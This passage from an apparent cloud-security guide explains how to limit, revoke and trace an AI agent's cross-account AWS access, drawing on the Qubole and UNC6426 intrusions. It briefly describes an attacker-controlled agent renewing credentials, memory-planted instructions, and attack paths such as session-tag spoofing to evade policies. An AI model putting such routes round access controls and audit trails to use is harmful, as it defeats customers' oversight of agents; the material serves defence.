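The victims' policies probably trusted Qubole's whole account. Morrow and colleagues describe this kind of policy as typical for such vendors, and it would explain why a user with no known legitimate work could enter so many accounts. A policy that listed one role would have blocked both users' direct calls. The attacker might still have reached that role in one more step, depending on the users' permissions inside Qubole's account, which nobody has published.

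A customer whose trust policy listed only the IAM user that Qubole's platform actually used would have been safe only until 18 October. A narrow trust policy works best when the trusted identity's credentials are hard to steal. An IAM user can have a permanent key, so the vendor should give customers a role to trust instead.

The network condition is the strongest line in the table because it doesn't depend on which of Qubole's identities the attacker held. Sentra found that all the activity came from OVH and Mullvad, and none from Qubole's own network. If Qubole had given its customers a fixed list of addresses, a condition with that list would have blocked every call that Sentra and Wiz describe. The list would have to contain only Qubole's own addresses, because a list of everything AWS owns would let in anyone who rented a server there.

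Sentra, which sells software that detects unusual use of data, argues that only such software and narrow access to the data can stop this kind of attack. It leaves out a cheaper defence that its own evidence about the attacker's networks supports, which is to restrict the networks from which a role can be assumed. But Sentra is right that the trust policy isn't enough. An attacker who had broken into Qubole's servers instead of copying its keys could have met every condition in the table, and only the roles' permissions would then have limited the theft.

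The attacker named sessions `quiam-enum` and `quiam-scope-full`, and both names were accepted. A required format would have blocked them. The error wouldn't have told the attacker much, so the attacker would have had to find real session names in logs to get past it. That is a modest obstacle, but an unexpected refused request from a vendor's account is also a good early warning.

### Trusting an outside identity provider

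Some callers have no AWS identity. The vendor might keep the broker's code on GitHub and use GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, to install each new version in AWS. GitHub signs a token for the job using the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard, and the job exchanges the token for a role's temporary credentials, so the vendor doesn't have to store an AWS key on GitHub.

The role's trust policy lists GitHub as the principal and checks the token's contents:

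```
"Principal": {
  "Federated": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:oidc-provider/token.actions.githubusercontent.com"
},
"Action": "sts:AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity",
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": {
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:aud": "sts.amazonaws.com",
    "token.actions.githubusercontent.com:sub":
      "repo:vendor-example/broker:ref:refs/heads/main"
  }
}
```

The `aud` value is the audience, the service the token is meant for. The `sub` value is the subject, which identifies the job. Here it allows only jobs from the main branch of the vendor's `broker` repository. That branch holds the approved version of the code.

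A trust policy that doesn't check the token's subject is dangerous because GitHub signs tokens for all its users. A stranger can create a repository, run a job there and request a token with the same audience. GitHub's signature would be genuine and the audience would match, so AWS would let the stranger assume the role.

The trust policy also needs to check the token's subject when the identity provider is private. If the vendor issues tokens to its own agents and the diagnosis role accepts any of those tokens, the support agent can use its token to assume the diagnosis role.

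A subject can be correct and still let in an attacker. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes a 2025 intrusion by a group it calls UNC6426. The intrusion began when an unknown group put malicious code into Nx, a popular tool for software developers. An employee of the victim had an Nx plug-in, and an automatic update ran the code. The code used an AI tool already on the employee's computer to search for files that might contain credentials, and stole the employee's GitHub token and posted it publicly.

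Two days later, UNC6426 was exploring the victim's GitHub account with Nord Stream, a tool that runs malicious jobs to extract secrets. UNC6426 used the tool to get the credentials of a service account, a GitHub login meant for software. The next day, it used that login to exchange a GitHub token for a role in the victim's production AWS account.

The role existed to install software through CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates resources from a template. It could also create other roles. UNC6426 submitted a template whose only purpose was to create a role with full administrator access. The intruder then copied files from storage, shut down production servers and databases, and made the company's private code public. UNC6426 went from one stolen token to full control of the account in less than 72 hours. The company noticed three days after the first compromise and quickly removed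 the intruder.

Google blames the role's broad permissions and doesn't report a missing subject condition. The attacker was inside the victim's GitHub account, so a condition that accepted any of the company's repositories would have let the attacker in. A condition limited to one repository and its main branch might have helped if the service account couldn't change that branch without another user's review, but Google doesn't give enough detail about the account to tell whether it could.

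Google's advice is mostly about what the role can do. A role that only updates existing systems doesn't need permission to create new resources from CloudFormation templates, and creating roles should require a separate approval. The vendor should protect the pipeline that installs the broker as carefully as the broker itself, because someone who controls the pipeline can replace the broker's code with a version that gives access to all 40 accounts.

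### Why every account needs its own policy, and how to set a ceiling

A trust policy belongs to one role in one account, and a copy of it is usually wrong in another account. For example, customer 23's `AgentEntry` has to trust `customer-23` and require customer 23's external ID. An OIDC provider must also be in the same account as the role that trusts it, so a company that gives GitHub access to three accounts has to set up the provider in each one.

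Trust policies for different accounts can safely share a template if the role, the external ID and the addresses are filled in for each account. If a vendor has several AWS accounts, listing them all in a customer's policy adds risk, because each entry in a `Principal` list grants access independently and a thief needs credentials from only one. A customer with separate test and production accounts may also want different rules for each, such as no repair role in production.

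A company with dozens of accounts can't rely on everyone to write these policies well, so it also needs limits that apply to the whole organisation. Service control policies can't do this job, because the vendor's role isn't one of the company's own identities. AWS has a second kind of organisation-wide rule, the resource control policy (RCP), which limits access to the company's resources, including its roles, whoever the caller is. Customer 17 could use this statement:

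```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEqualsIfExists": {
      "aws:PrincipalOrgID": "o-c17example",
      "aws:PrincipalAccount": "111111111111"
    },
    "BoolIfExists": { "aws:PrincipalIsAWSService": "false" }
  }
}
```

The resource control policy (RCP) blocks callers from outside customer 17's organisation, except those in the vendor's account and AWS services. If an engineer later writes a trust policy that admits another company's account, that company still can't get in until someone adds it to the central list. The RCP grants no access by itself, so the vendor also needs the trust policy on `AgentEntry`. RCPs don't cover an organisation's management account, which is another reason not to create vendor roles there.

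Changing the `Action` line to deny outsiders every STS call, instead of only AssumeRole, would block GitLab CI jobs. KBY Technologies' *Adding sts:\* to an Identity-Perimeter RCP Stops GitLab CI Jobs Assuming AWS* describes this problem. The jobs identify themselves with OIDC tokens and have no organisation ID. `IfExists` makes the comparison count as true when the value is missing, so AWS treats the jobs as outsiders and refuses them in every account the rule covers.

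KBY Technologies recommends narrowing the actions and adding checks for OIDC callers in the same update. Narrowing the actions alone would get the jobs running again but leave no organisation-wide limit on tokens from outside providers. A company should try the rule on a test account first, since one mistake can block software installation everywhere.

This limit would have helped former Qubole customers, who could have blocked Qubole's access through every forgotten role at once by deleting its account number from their list of allowed accounts. It wouldn't have protected active customers, because their lists would have included Qubole's account.

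### Finding and removing trust that nobody uses

Most of the roles in the Qubole case no longer had a legitimate use, so deleting them would have protected more victims than any condition in their trust policies. Before the attack, Sentra had flagged one of them as unused for months but still able to reach sensitive data.

The search starts with a list of every role that an outsider can assume. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer produces this list by reading the policies in an account or organisation. Somebody then has to match each outside account number to a company and check whether its contract is still running. Twelve-digit account numbers are hard to recognise, so it helps to tag each vendor role with the vendor's name and the employee responsible for it.

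AWS also records when each role was last used, but a recent date doesn't prove that the role is needed. Anyone reviewing the forgotten Qubole roles in November would have seen recent activity from the attacker and might have kept the roles because of it. A reviewer also needs to know who used the role and from where.

Some trust policies list a string such as `AROAW4GTDFISYQEXAMPLE` where an ARN should be. According to AWS, this is the internal ID of a deleted user or role. Nobody can assume the role through that entry, but it often means that the connection ended and nobody cleaned up the policy, so the other entries are worth reviewing.

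When customer 17 stops using the vendor, the customer can first remove the vendor from the `AgentEntry` policy and wait a few weeks to see whether anything breaks. If nothing does, it should delete all three roles, because a role with no trusted caller is harmless only until somebody edits its trust policy.

A customer that suspects a theft needs to revoke existing sessions immediately. Changing the trust policy stops only new sessions, and replacing credentials doesn't end existing ones either, as Le Monde Informatique notes in reporting Wiz's advice to Qubole's customers. Wiz also told them to search their CloudTrail records from 1 October for role assumptions from Qubole's account, especially from addresses outside AWS, and then to check what each session did.

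A customer can also make the trust expire by adding a condition on `aws:CurrentTime` that blocks new sessions after the contract's end date. This works even if no one still at the company remembers the vendor. If the customer renews the contract but forgets to change the date, the agent will lose access, possibly during an outage. A reminder a month before the date should prevent that.

The vendor can help by deleting its `customer-17` role when the contract ends, along with the ARN and external ID in its records. A policy that lists only that role then no longer grants anyone access. But if customer 17 trusted the vendor's whole account, every other identity there with the right permission could still get in, and only customer 17 can remove that access. The vendor should send departing customers the names of the roles to delete, and it can test a few weeks later whether its calls still succeed.

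## Limiting what each session can do and how long it lasts

Even under a sound trust policy, a session has every permission of its role. Customer 17's diagnosis role needs enough access to diagnose any outage the company might have, but a single investigation needs only part of that access. The credential broker can request a session that has fewer permissions than the role and expires soon after the work is done.

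Suppose customer 17 keeps its logs in 25 buckets, which are containers for files in Amazon S3, AWS's storage service. `AgentDiagnosis` can read all 25, but outage 4821 affects only the web shop, which writes its logs to three of them.

### Session policies

A session policy is a policy that the caller sends with the AssumeRole request, and it limits only the session that the request creates. AWS defines the session's permissions as the intersection of the role's permissions policy and the session policy. A request succeeds only if both allow it, and an explicit denial in either one overrides any permission. For outage 4821, the broker sends this:

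```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["s3:ListBucket", "s3:GetObject"],
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:s3:::c17-web-logs",
        "arn:aws:s3:::c17-web-logs/*",
        "arn:aws:s3:::c17-app-logs",
        "arn:aws:s3:::c17-app-logs/*",
        "arn:aws:s3:::c17-deploy-logs",
        "arn:aws:s3:::c17-deploy-logs/*"
      ]
    }
  ]
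}
```

Each bucket appears twice because listing files is an action on the bucket and reading them is an action on its contents. The result for different requests would be:

| Request | Role allows it | Session policy allows it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file in `c17-web-logs` | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read a file in one of the other 22 buckets | Yes | No | Refused |
| Delete a file in `c17-web-logs` | No | No | Refused |
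| Check the status of a server | Yes | No | Refused |

A session policy has to list everything the task needs, so the broker must add permission to read server status and performance figures if the agent will use them. Adding a permission the role lacks has no effect.

The caller decides whether to send a session policy, so the broker should make the call instead of the agent. The broker should also choose the buckets itself, using a table that matches each of the customer's systems to its logs.

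AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* explains that a session policy doesn't carry over to the next role in the chain, because AWS ignores the earlier caller's policies. The broker therefore has to send a policy when it assumes `AgentDiagnosis`, the last role in the chain. It can send a different policy when it assumes `AgentEntry`, allowing that session to assume `AgentDiagnosis` but not `AgentRepair`. If the `AgentEntry` credentials leaked during a routine investigation, nobody could use them to assume `AgentRepair`.

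Session policies can contain conditions too. The broker has the agent's network address, so it can allow access to the three buckets only from that address. Stolen `AgentDiagnosis` credentials would then fail on another machine, even if customer 17 had no network rule of its own.

Session policies also protect the vendor from a customer's overly broad role. Customers often attach AWS's ready-made `ReadOnlyAccess` policy to a vendor's role because it sounds safe. Datadog points out that this policy gives access to all the data in the account's buckets and database tables, and to stored settings that typically include secrets. Datadog recommends session policies for vendors whose products consist of several small services, so that an attacker who takes over one service gets only the permissions that service requests.

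The one exception to the intersection is when a bucket's own policy lists a single session by its full ARN as a principal. AWS then grants the access even if the session policy leaves it out. If the bucket policy lists the `AgentDiagnosis` role instead, the session policy still applies. The caller chooses the session name, so a bucket policy that grants access to a session called `outage-debug` grants it to anyone who can assume the role and use that name. Customer 17 should list roles, not sessions, in its bucket policies. The broker can also explicitly deny access to everything outside the three buckets, which overrides the bucket policy.

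### When a session policy doesn't fit

AWS accepts one JSON session policy and up to ten managed policies, which are saved in an account under their own ARNs. AWS limits the JSON and those ARNs to 2,048 characters in total and doesn't raise the limit on request. Without spaces and line breaks, the policy above takes about 290 characters. Each extra bucket adds about 60, so the broker could list about 30 buckets before reaching the limit.

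A shorter policy can still fail because AWS compresses the session policies and any session tags into the session token, which has its own size limit. The caller can't easily predict the compressed size. HashiCorp's *When generating AWS secrets in Vault the following error was returned* describes this failure in Vault, a program that companies use to store secrets and issue credentials. AWS refused Vault's request because the policy took up 119% of the allowed space. A successful response includes the percentage used in a field named `SessionTokenUtilization`, which replaces the older `PackedPolicySize`. The broker should record this figure and warn the vendor when it gets high. Otherwise, the vendor may not learn of the problem until a call fails during an outage.

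AWS's *How do I resolve the "PackedPolicyTooLarge" error* suggests removing optional statement names and replacing long lists with wildcards. A wildcard can match buckets the session doesn't need. For example, `c17-*-logs` is shorter than three bucket names, but it also matches `c17-payroll-logs`. The role still limits the session to the original 25 buckets, so an overly broad wildcard weakens the session's restrictions but doesn't give it access to any bucket outside those 25.

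Managed policies work better for long lists. Customer 17 could save a policy called `WebShopLogs` in its account, and the broker would send only the policy's ARN. The policy can be up to 6,144 characters long. It must be in the same account as the role, so customer 17 can review the text and add buckets without asking the vendor to change its software.

AWS's *Create fine-grained session permissions using IAM managed policies* gives a similar example. A company's broker lets developers in California assume a role with full control of virtual servers, but it attaches a managed policy that lets them launch servers only in AWS's California region. The company doesn't need a separate role for each location.

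Sending more policies doesn't always narrow a session. If the broker sends both `WebShopLogs` and `PayrollLogs`, the session can read whatever either policy allows, within the role's permissions. To narrow a session that uses a managed policy, the broker should add a denial, such as one that blocks requests from any address except the agent's.

### Session tags and shared roles

A session tag is a key-value label, such as `Customer` and `c17`, that the caller attaches to a session. Policies can compare the tag with the requested resource, so one role can serve many customers.

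Suppose the vendor keeps notes on past outages in a single bucket in its own account, with a folder for each customer. A shared `case-notes` role could have this permission:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::vendor-case-notes/${aws:PrincipalTag/Customer}/*"
}
```

When the broker opens a session with the tag `Customer=c17`, AWS puts `c17` into the path, and the session can read only that folder. A session without the tag can't read any of the folders.

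A call that passes session tags fails unless the role's trust policy allows `sts:TagSession` as well as `sts:AssumeRole`. According to AWS, a session can have up to 50 tags, each with a single value. A tag normally ends with its session, but the caller can mark it as transitive, and AWS then copies it to every later session in the chain. No later caller can replace it, because a request that sets an inherited tag again fails.

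Tags attached to a role don't carry over when that role assumes another. The vendor's `PrincipalType: Agent` tag on `agent-role-diagnosis` is lost at the next role in the chain unless the caller also passes it as a transitive session tag.

Session tags can also weaken a rule that depends on role tags, because a session tag overrides a role tag with the same key. Suppose customer 17 has tagged `AgentEntry` with `PrincipalType: Agent` and uses a service control policy to stop agents from assuming its engineers' roles. If the vendor could pass any tag, it could open an `AgentEntry` session with `PrincipalType: HumanOperator`, and the rule would no longer apply. Customer 17 should use the `aws:TagKeys` condition to restrict the vendor to the tag keys it needs.

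#### One shared role or one role per customer

The vendor could replace its 40 customer roles with a single `customer-access` role. The broker would tag each session with the customer's number, and customer 17's trust policy would accept `customer-access` only with the tag `Customer=c17`. A thief who stole a session with that tag could enter only customer 17's account, as with a stolen `customer-17` session.

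The shared role is easier to maintain, but keeping customers separate now depends on who can set the tag. If a mistake in the role's trust policy let the support agent open tagged sessions, that agent could reach any of the 40 customers, while the same mistake in the `customer-17` policy would expose only that customer. The separation also depends on every customer adding the tag condition correctly. Cutting off one customer means writing a denial for its tag instead of deleting a role.

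AWS allows 1,000 roles in an account by default and up to 10,000 on request, so a vendor with 40 customers has room for separate roles and should prefer them for entering customers' accounts. A vendor with many thousands of customers may have to use tags. For the case notes, where the vendor controls both the role and the bucket, a shared role is reasonable however many customers the vendor has.

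### Permissions boundaries

Customer 17 can't depend on the vendor's session policies, because someone who stole the broker's credentials could assume the roles without sending a session policy and read all 25 buckets. The customer can set its own limit with a permissions boundary, which is a managed policy attached to a role that caps the role's permissions in every session until somebody removes it.

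A permissions boundary doesn't grant any permissions. The role's permissions policy, the boundary and any session policy must all allow a request. If the diagnosis role already has a narrow permissions policy, a boundary with the same content has no effect until someone widens that access. For example, an engineer might attach an administrator's policy to the role to fix a failing investigation and forget to remove it. If the boundary allows only reading logs, performance figures and configuration, the role still can't delete a database.

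The people who edit the role's permissions must not be able to edit or remove the boundary. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, an administrator, María, lets a colleague, Zhang, create users only if he attaches the company's boundary to them. When Zhang forgets, his request to create a user fails. Customer 17 could set the same rule for the team that manages its agent roles.

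Boundaries have the same gap as session policies. If a secret's own policy allows a particular `AgentDiagnosis` session to read it, that session can do so even though the boundary doesn't mention secrets. The boundary should therefore explicitly deny the most dangerous actions, including reading secrets and changing permissions, instead of just leaving them out.

AWS recommends permissions boundaries for all agent roles and session policies for individual tasks. Customer 17 can put its permanent limits in the boundary and let the vendor narrow each session further with a session policy.

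### Choosing how long a session lasts

Because the agent uses a chain, each session can last at most one hour, which is also the default. The broker can choose a shorter duration, down to 15 minutes. Each role also has its own maximum. AWS's *Update settings for a role* says that administrators can set this maximum from one to 12 hours and that a change affects only later sessions.

The maximum session length can't be set below one hour, so customer 17 can't use it to enforce 15-minute sessions. The vendor's broker has to request them, and a thief with the broker's credentials would request the full hour instead.

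Most investigations should run in the shortest session that lets them finish without a renewal. If diagnosing an outage usually takes ten minutes, a 15-minute session is enough. For a task that usually takes 25 minutes, the vendor could use one 30-minute session or renew a 15-minute one.

Shorter sessions require more AssumeRole calls for longer jobs. With one-hour sessions, the three-hour log analysis described earlier needs four diagnosis sessions and 12 calls. With 15-minute sessions renewed two minutes before they expire, it needs 14 sessions and 42 calls. In return, a credential left in a log or crash report stops working within 15 minutes instead of an hour.

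Renewing sessions every 13 minutes stays well within AWS's limits on STS requests. An account can make 600 requests a second in each region, and AWS counts a request only against the caller's account. Two of the three calls in the chain come from the vendor's account, so the vendor could run the chain 300 times a second. Even if all 40 customers had an investigation running continuously, the vendor would make only about one request every ten seconds.

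The main drawback of renewing sessions is that any renewal can fail, perhaps because of a network fault, and interrupt the job. The broker can make fewer calls by keeping its `AgentEntry` session for an hour and renewing only the `AgentDiagnosis` session, but the customer then needs longer to cut off access. If customer 17 removes its trust in the vendor, the broker can keep opening diagnosis sessions until its `AgentEntry` session expires.

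A repair may need much less than 15 minutes. The broker can add a condition on `aws:CurrentTime` to the session policy, so that the permission to roll back a release ends at 14:05 even though the credentials last until 14:15.

### What a short session protects against

Short lifetimes greatly reduce how long a thief can misuse a stolen credential if the thief finds it late, but they help much less against an attacker who is already watching. They are a common selling point. 林, for example, writes that they greatly reduce the period in which someone can misuse a stolen credential from AWS's new agent identities.

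In a 2020 security test by SpecterOps, expiry made leaked credentials harder to exploit but didn't stop the testers from using them. The testers found a publicly accessible log in which a client's system recorded temporary credentials as it issued them. Each set lasted an hour, so older entries were useless. The testers wrote a program that alerted them whenever a new set appeared, and used the credentials before they expired. They also used a tool that exchanged an hour-long credential for a 12-hour session in the AWS web console.

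Expiry doesn't stop an attacker who moves as fast as the one in AWS's decoy. It also doesn't stop an attacker who still controls the agent, because when the credentials run out, the misled agent sends its task token to the broker and receives new ones. The broker should limit the whole task as well as each session. It could close a routine diagnosis after an hour unless an employee extends it, and set a four-hour limit when somebody starts the long log analysis.

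If the vendor has time to build only one of these limits, it should build the session policy. A fast attacker can copy a lot from 25 buckets in 15 minutes, and would probably do less harm with an hour in the three that belong to the web shop. Short sessions are still worth having because they take little work to add.

### Ending a session early

AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that nobody can revoke temporary credentials once AWS has issued them. But AWS checks their permissions each time someone uses them, so an administrator can make them useless by adding a deny policy to the role.

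The IAM console has a "Revoke active sessions" button for this. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that the button attaches a policy named `AWSRevokeOlderSessions`, which denies everything to sessions that began before a set time:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "DateLessThan": {
      "aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-12-05T14:21:00Z"
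    }
  }
}
```

AWS sets the cutoff time about 30 seconds ahead to catch sessions that begin while the change is spreading through its systems. The denial applies to every earlier session of the role, including legitimate ones, but not to sessions that begin later. If the attacker can still assume the role, they can open a new session, so the administrator has to block new sessions first.

Denying access in the role's policy is more thorough than removing the role's permissions. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that a session may still have access through a policy on a bucket or other resource unless the role's policy explicitly denies it.

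#### Sessions further down the chain

Revoking one role's sessions doesn't end sessions of other roles already opened from them. If the vendor revokes every `customer-17` session at 14:21, an `AgentDiagnosis` session that began at 14:15 keeps working, because its permissions don't depend on the earlier roles. AWS describes the same problem with employees, who can still use credentials for a second role if they assumed it before their company blocked their first.

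If the broker has set a source identity, a single condition can pick out all of the task's sessions:

```
"Condition": {
  "StringEquals": { "aws:SourceIdentity": "task-4821" }
}
```

Customer 17 can add a deny statement with this condition to each of its agent roles without stopping other investigations. A company whose roles are all in its own organisation can put the statement in one service control policy, which covers every account except the management account, where a separate deny statement is needed. The session name is less reliable than the source identity for this purpose, because the caller can choose a new name each time it assumes another role in the chain.

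A transitive session tag with the task number could serve the same purpose. The patent document *Invalidating AWS temporary role assumption access credentials* describes a system that combines session tags and session policies to cancel credentials before they expire.

#### The steps for customer 17

Suppose that at 14:20 the vendor notices the agent on task 4821 sending log lines to an unknown address. The two companies should act in this order:

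1. The vendor closes task 4821, so that the broker issues no more credentials for it, and stops the agent's program. An attacker who has copied the current credentials can still use them.
2. The vendor gives customer 17 the task number, the roles involved and the time the session expires.
3. Customer 17 adds the source identity denial to `AgentEntry`, `AgentDiagnosis` and `AgentRepair`.
4. The vendor repeats a harmless read request with the agent's credentials until AWS refuses it. AWS says that policy changes can take a few minutes to work.
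5. Customer 17 removes the denial after the task's last session has expired.

This isn't enough if someone may have stolen the broker's credentials, because the thief can start a new chain with any source identity. The vendor then has to block the broker's role and revoke the sessions of that role and of `customer-17`. Customer 17 should remove the vendor from the `AgentEntry` trust policy, revoke the sessions of `AgentEntry`, and only then revoke those of `AgentDiagnosis` and `AgentRepair`. If customer 17 revoked the diagnosis sessions first, a thief with a live `AgentEntry` session could immediately open a new one.

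If customer 17 uses AWS's temporary delegation for repairs instead of a permanent role, it can end the vendor's access from its own IAM console. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* says that either the person who started the request or an administrator can do this.

The vendor can't end sessions in its customers' accounts. Its service control policies don't apply there, and permission to edit the customers' roles would be far more dangerous than the access it was meant to control. After a theft from the broker, all 40 customers would have to act separately, some of them outside working hours. When it first connects an account, the vendor should give the customer a phone number to call and a tested script for revoking the three roles.

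## Tracing the agent in cloud access logs

Before customer 17 can revoke the right sessions, it has to know which ones the agent used and what the agent did in them. CloudTrail records this, including calls to STS, and is on from the moment a company opens an AWS account. But each account has its own log, so when the vendor's agent enters customer 17's account, part of the evidence is in the vendor's log and part in the customer's.

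### What each account records

When the vendor's `customer-17` role assumes `AgentEntry`, an entry appears in both logs. Before AWS (2016) announced this change, the account that owned the role didn't get a copy. Customer 17's copy looks like this, with some fields left out:

```
{
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AWSAccount",
    "principalId": "AROAEXAMPLECUST17:outage-4821",
    "accountId": "111111111111"
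  },
  "eventTime": "2026-12-05T14:10:02Z",
  "eventName": "AssumeRole",
  "sourceIPAddress": "203.0.113.24",
  "requestParameters": {
    "roleArn": "arn:aws:iam::222222222222:role/AgentEntry",
    "roleSessionName": "outage-4821",
    "externalId": "c17-8f2e0b7a",
    "sourceIdentity": "task-4821"
  },
  "responseElements": {
    "credentials": { "accessKeyId": "ASIA...ENT" }
  },
  "sharedEventID": "b7c1e0d2-..."
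}
```

The `userIdentity` field describes the caller. Customer 17 sees only the vendor's account number and the caller's unique ID, with the type `AWSAccount`, which AWS uses for outside callers like this one. The vendor's copy has the role's full name instead. Customer 17 can't tell from the ID which role made the call, but can easily spot an unfamiliar ID. Morrow and colleagues used IDs of this kind to tell the two stolen Qubole users apart.

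`requestParameters` contains what the caller sent, including the session name, external ID and source identity. `responseElements` contains what STS returned, including the ID of the new access key. According to AWS, CloudTrail leaves out the secret half of the key, so reading the log isn't enough to use the credentials. Both copies of the event have the same `sharedEventID`.

CloudTrail classifies AssumeRole as a read-only call, even though it returns credentials. An administrator who stores only write events to save money will therefore have no record of any role assumption.

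CloudTrail also doesn't record refused cross-account requests in the account that owns the role. If someone in the vendor's account tries a hundred wrong external IDs on `AgentEntry`, none of the attempts appear in customer 17's log, and only the vendor can see them.

### From a deleted file back to the task

Suppose a settings file disappears from customer 17's `c17-releases` bucket during the repair of outage 4821. The credential broker obtained the repair credentials, and customer 17 had switched on logging for deletions in that bucket. Between them, the two companies have these entries:

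| Time | Call | Whose log | Key that signed the call | New key in the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10:01 | AssumeRole on `customer-17` | Vendor | `ASIA...BRK` | `ASIA...C17` |
| 14:10:02 | AssumeRole on `AgentEntry` | Both | `ASIA...C17` (vendor's copy only) | `ASIA...ENT` |
| 14:10:03 | AssumeRole on `AgentRepair` | Customer 17 | `ASIA...ENT` | `ASIA...REP` |
| 14:12:40 | DeleteObject on `settings.json` | Customer 17 | `ASIA...REP` | None |

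The key that signs each call is the new key from the call before. An investigator can therefore start with the deletion and work backwards:

1. The deletion's `userIdentity` contains the key `ASIA...REP` and an ARN ending in `AgentRepair/outage-4821`, which gives the role and the session name.
2. A search of customer 17's log for an AssumeRole response containing `ASIA...REP` finds the 14:10:03 entry. `AgentEntry` made that call with the key `ASIA...ENT`.
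3. A search for the response containing `ASIA...ENT` finds customer 17's copy of the 14:10:02 entry. The caller came from the vendor's account, and customer 17 can't follow it any further alone.
4. Customer 17 sends the `sharedEventID` to the vendor, which finds its own copy. The caller was the `customer-17` role, using `ASIA...C17`.
5. A search of the vendor's log for the response containing `ASIA...C17` finds the 14:10:01 entry. The caller was the broker's role.
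6. The broker's own record for `ASIA...REP` gives the task, the agent session that received the key and the engineer who approved the repair.

The agent's execution role doesn't appear in any of these entries, because the broker made all three AssumeRole calls. Without a broker, the caller at 14:10:01 would have been the agent's own role.

AWS warns that CloudTrail's log files aren't in any particular order, so the investigator has to sort the entries by time as well as match the keys. A company with many accounts can automate this. AWS describes a system of Lambda functions that link a role assumption in one account to the calls that follow in another.

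The fourth step depends on the vendor's cooperation. Pettibone explains in *Sharing AWS CloudTrail Log Files Between Accounts* that a company can share its log files with an account it doesn't own. The vendor shouldn't share complete files with a customer, though, because they contain the role ARNs and external IDs of the other 39 customers. It can copy out the entries for customer 17 and share only those.

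### Session names and source identity

AWS (2021) introduced source identity so that investigators would not have to piece together entries from several accounts. The broker's `task-4821` label stays the same along the chain, so each company can find its entries for the task with a single search for that label in its log.

Searching by session name is less reliable than searching by source identity, because the session name can change with each role in the chain. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that AWS refuses a request to assume the next role with a different source identity.

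Customer 17 can require both a session name and a source identity in the trust policy for `AgentEntry`:

```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/customer-17" },
  "Action": "sts:AssumeRole",
  "Condition": {
    "StringEquals": { "sts:ExternalId": "c17-8f2e0b7a" },
    "StringLike": {
      "sts:RoleSessionName": "outage-*",
      "sts:SourceIdentity": "task-*"
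    }
  }
},
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Principal": { "AWS": "arn:aws:iam::111111111111:role/customer-17" },
  "Action": "sts:SetSourceIdentity",
  "Condition": {
    "StringLike": { "sts:SourceIdentity": "task-*" }
  }
}
```

The first statement requires the session name and the label, and the second allows the caller to set the label. Because this link crosses accounts, the vendor must also allow `sts:SetSourceIdentity` in the permissions policy of `customer-17`.

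A source identity must be 2 to 64 characters long and can include only a few punctuation marks. Hyphens are allowed but colons aren't, so `task:4821` would have to be written as `task-4821`. AWS advises companies to try source identities on test roles, check that they appear in the logs and announce a deadline before requiring them. Engineers can't use the AWS console to switch to a role that requires a source identity, so they have to use the command line.

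If a thief steals the `AgentRepair` session from the agent, everything the thief does with it carries the label `task-4821`. The label shows which task the credentials came from, but not whether the agent or the thief used them. The source address may distinguish them if the thief worked from another machine.

A thief who has the broker's credentials can choose the labels, so they are not proof of which agent acted. The thief could even use the number of a real, open task and make an uninvolved agent look responsible. AWS doesn't check whether a source identity is true, and it tells companies to control who supplies the value.

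Key IDs are better evidence because AWS generates them. The broker should record the ID of every key it obtains in a log outside its own account. If CloudTrail shows a role assumption that returned a key the broker never recorded, somebody else is probably using the broker's credentials. To write false records, an attacker would need control of the broker, not just a copy of its credentials.

CloudTrail doesn't record a source identity when an AWS service acts on behalf of someone who signed in through a company login. A coding agent running under an engineer's login may therefore leave entries with no source identity whenever it gets a service to do the work.

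When one agent in a multi-agent system assumes another's role directly, AWS recommends putting the first agent's ID in the session name. Agents that send each other messages through AgentCore's Runtime don't assume each other's roles, so CloudTrail records no role chain between them, and the messages have to carry an identifier.

If customer 17 uses temporary delegation for repairs, the vendor's activity is easier to find. AWS's *CloudTrail* describes a newer field, `invokedByDelegate`, which contains the vendor's account number.

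### Why file reads can be missing

CloudTrail divides most activity into management events and data events. Management events are operations on resources, such as creating a bucket, editing a policy or assuming a role. Data events are operations on what the resources contain, such as reading or deleting a file in a bucket. CloudTrail records management events by default but records data events only where an administrator has switched them on, because a busy bucket can produce millions of them a day.

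Without data events, the 14:12:40 entry wouldn't exist. Customer 17 would know that an `AgentRepair` session was open when the file disappeared, but not that the session had deleted it.

Morrow and colleagues point out that the same gap hides theft, because management events record the role assumption and the bucket listing but not the reads that take the data. A Qubole customer without data events could see that the attacker had come in and listed its buckets, but not which files the attacker had taken. For buckets that hold sensitive data, they recommend either data events or S3's server access logs, which separately record requests to a bucket.

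A quiet period in CloudTrail is weak evidence that nothing happened, as a case in AWS's incident response guide shows. An intruder entered through a cross-account role under the session name `dev-migration-script`, although nobody had authorised a migration. The intruder listed the account's buckets at 14:31:22, looked inside one three seconds later, and deleted a financial report, a customer database and a backup between 14:45:12 and 14:45:25. According to the guide, CloudTrail had no events from this session in the 14 minutes before the first deletion, and the guide infers that the intruder was choosing targets and preparing a script. But the S3 access log in the same guide shows that the intruder copied the report and the customer database at 14:34.

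AgentCore has data events too, and AWS recommends recording them for operations on Memory, Gateway and Runtime. Zenity's researchers planted instructions in an agent's memory. A company that hadn't recorded these events would have trouble finding out when someone did that.

Logging data events usually costs little if a company chooses which buckets to log. AWS delivers one copy of management events free and has long charged 10 cents for every 100,000 data events, so logging 50 million requests a month would cost about $50, plus storage. Customer 17 could start with the buckets that hold customer data, backups and releases. Companies pay only for storage with server access logs, but AWS doesn't guarantee that these logs are complete, so they shouldn't be the only record of requests to an important bucket.

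### Storing logs where the agent can't reach them

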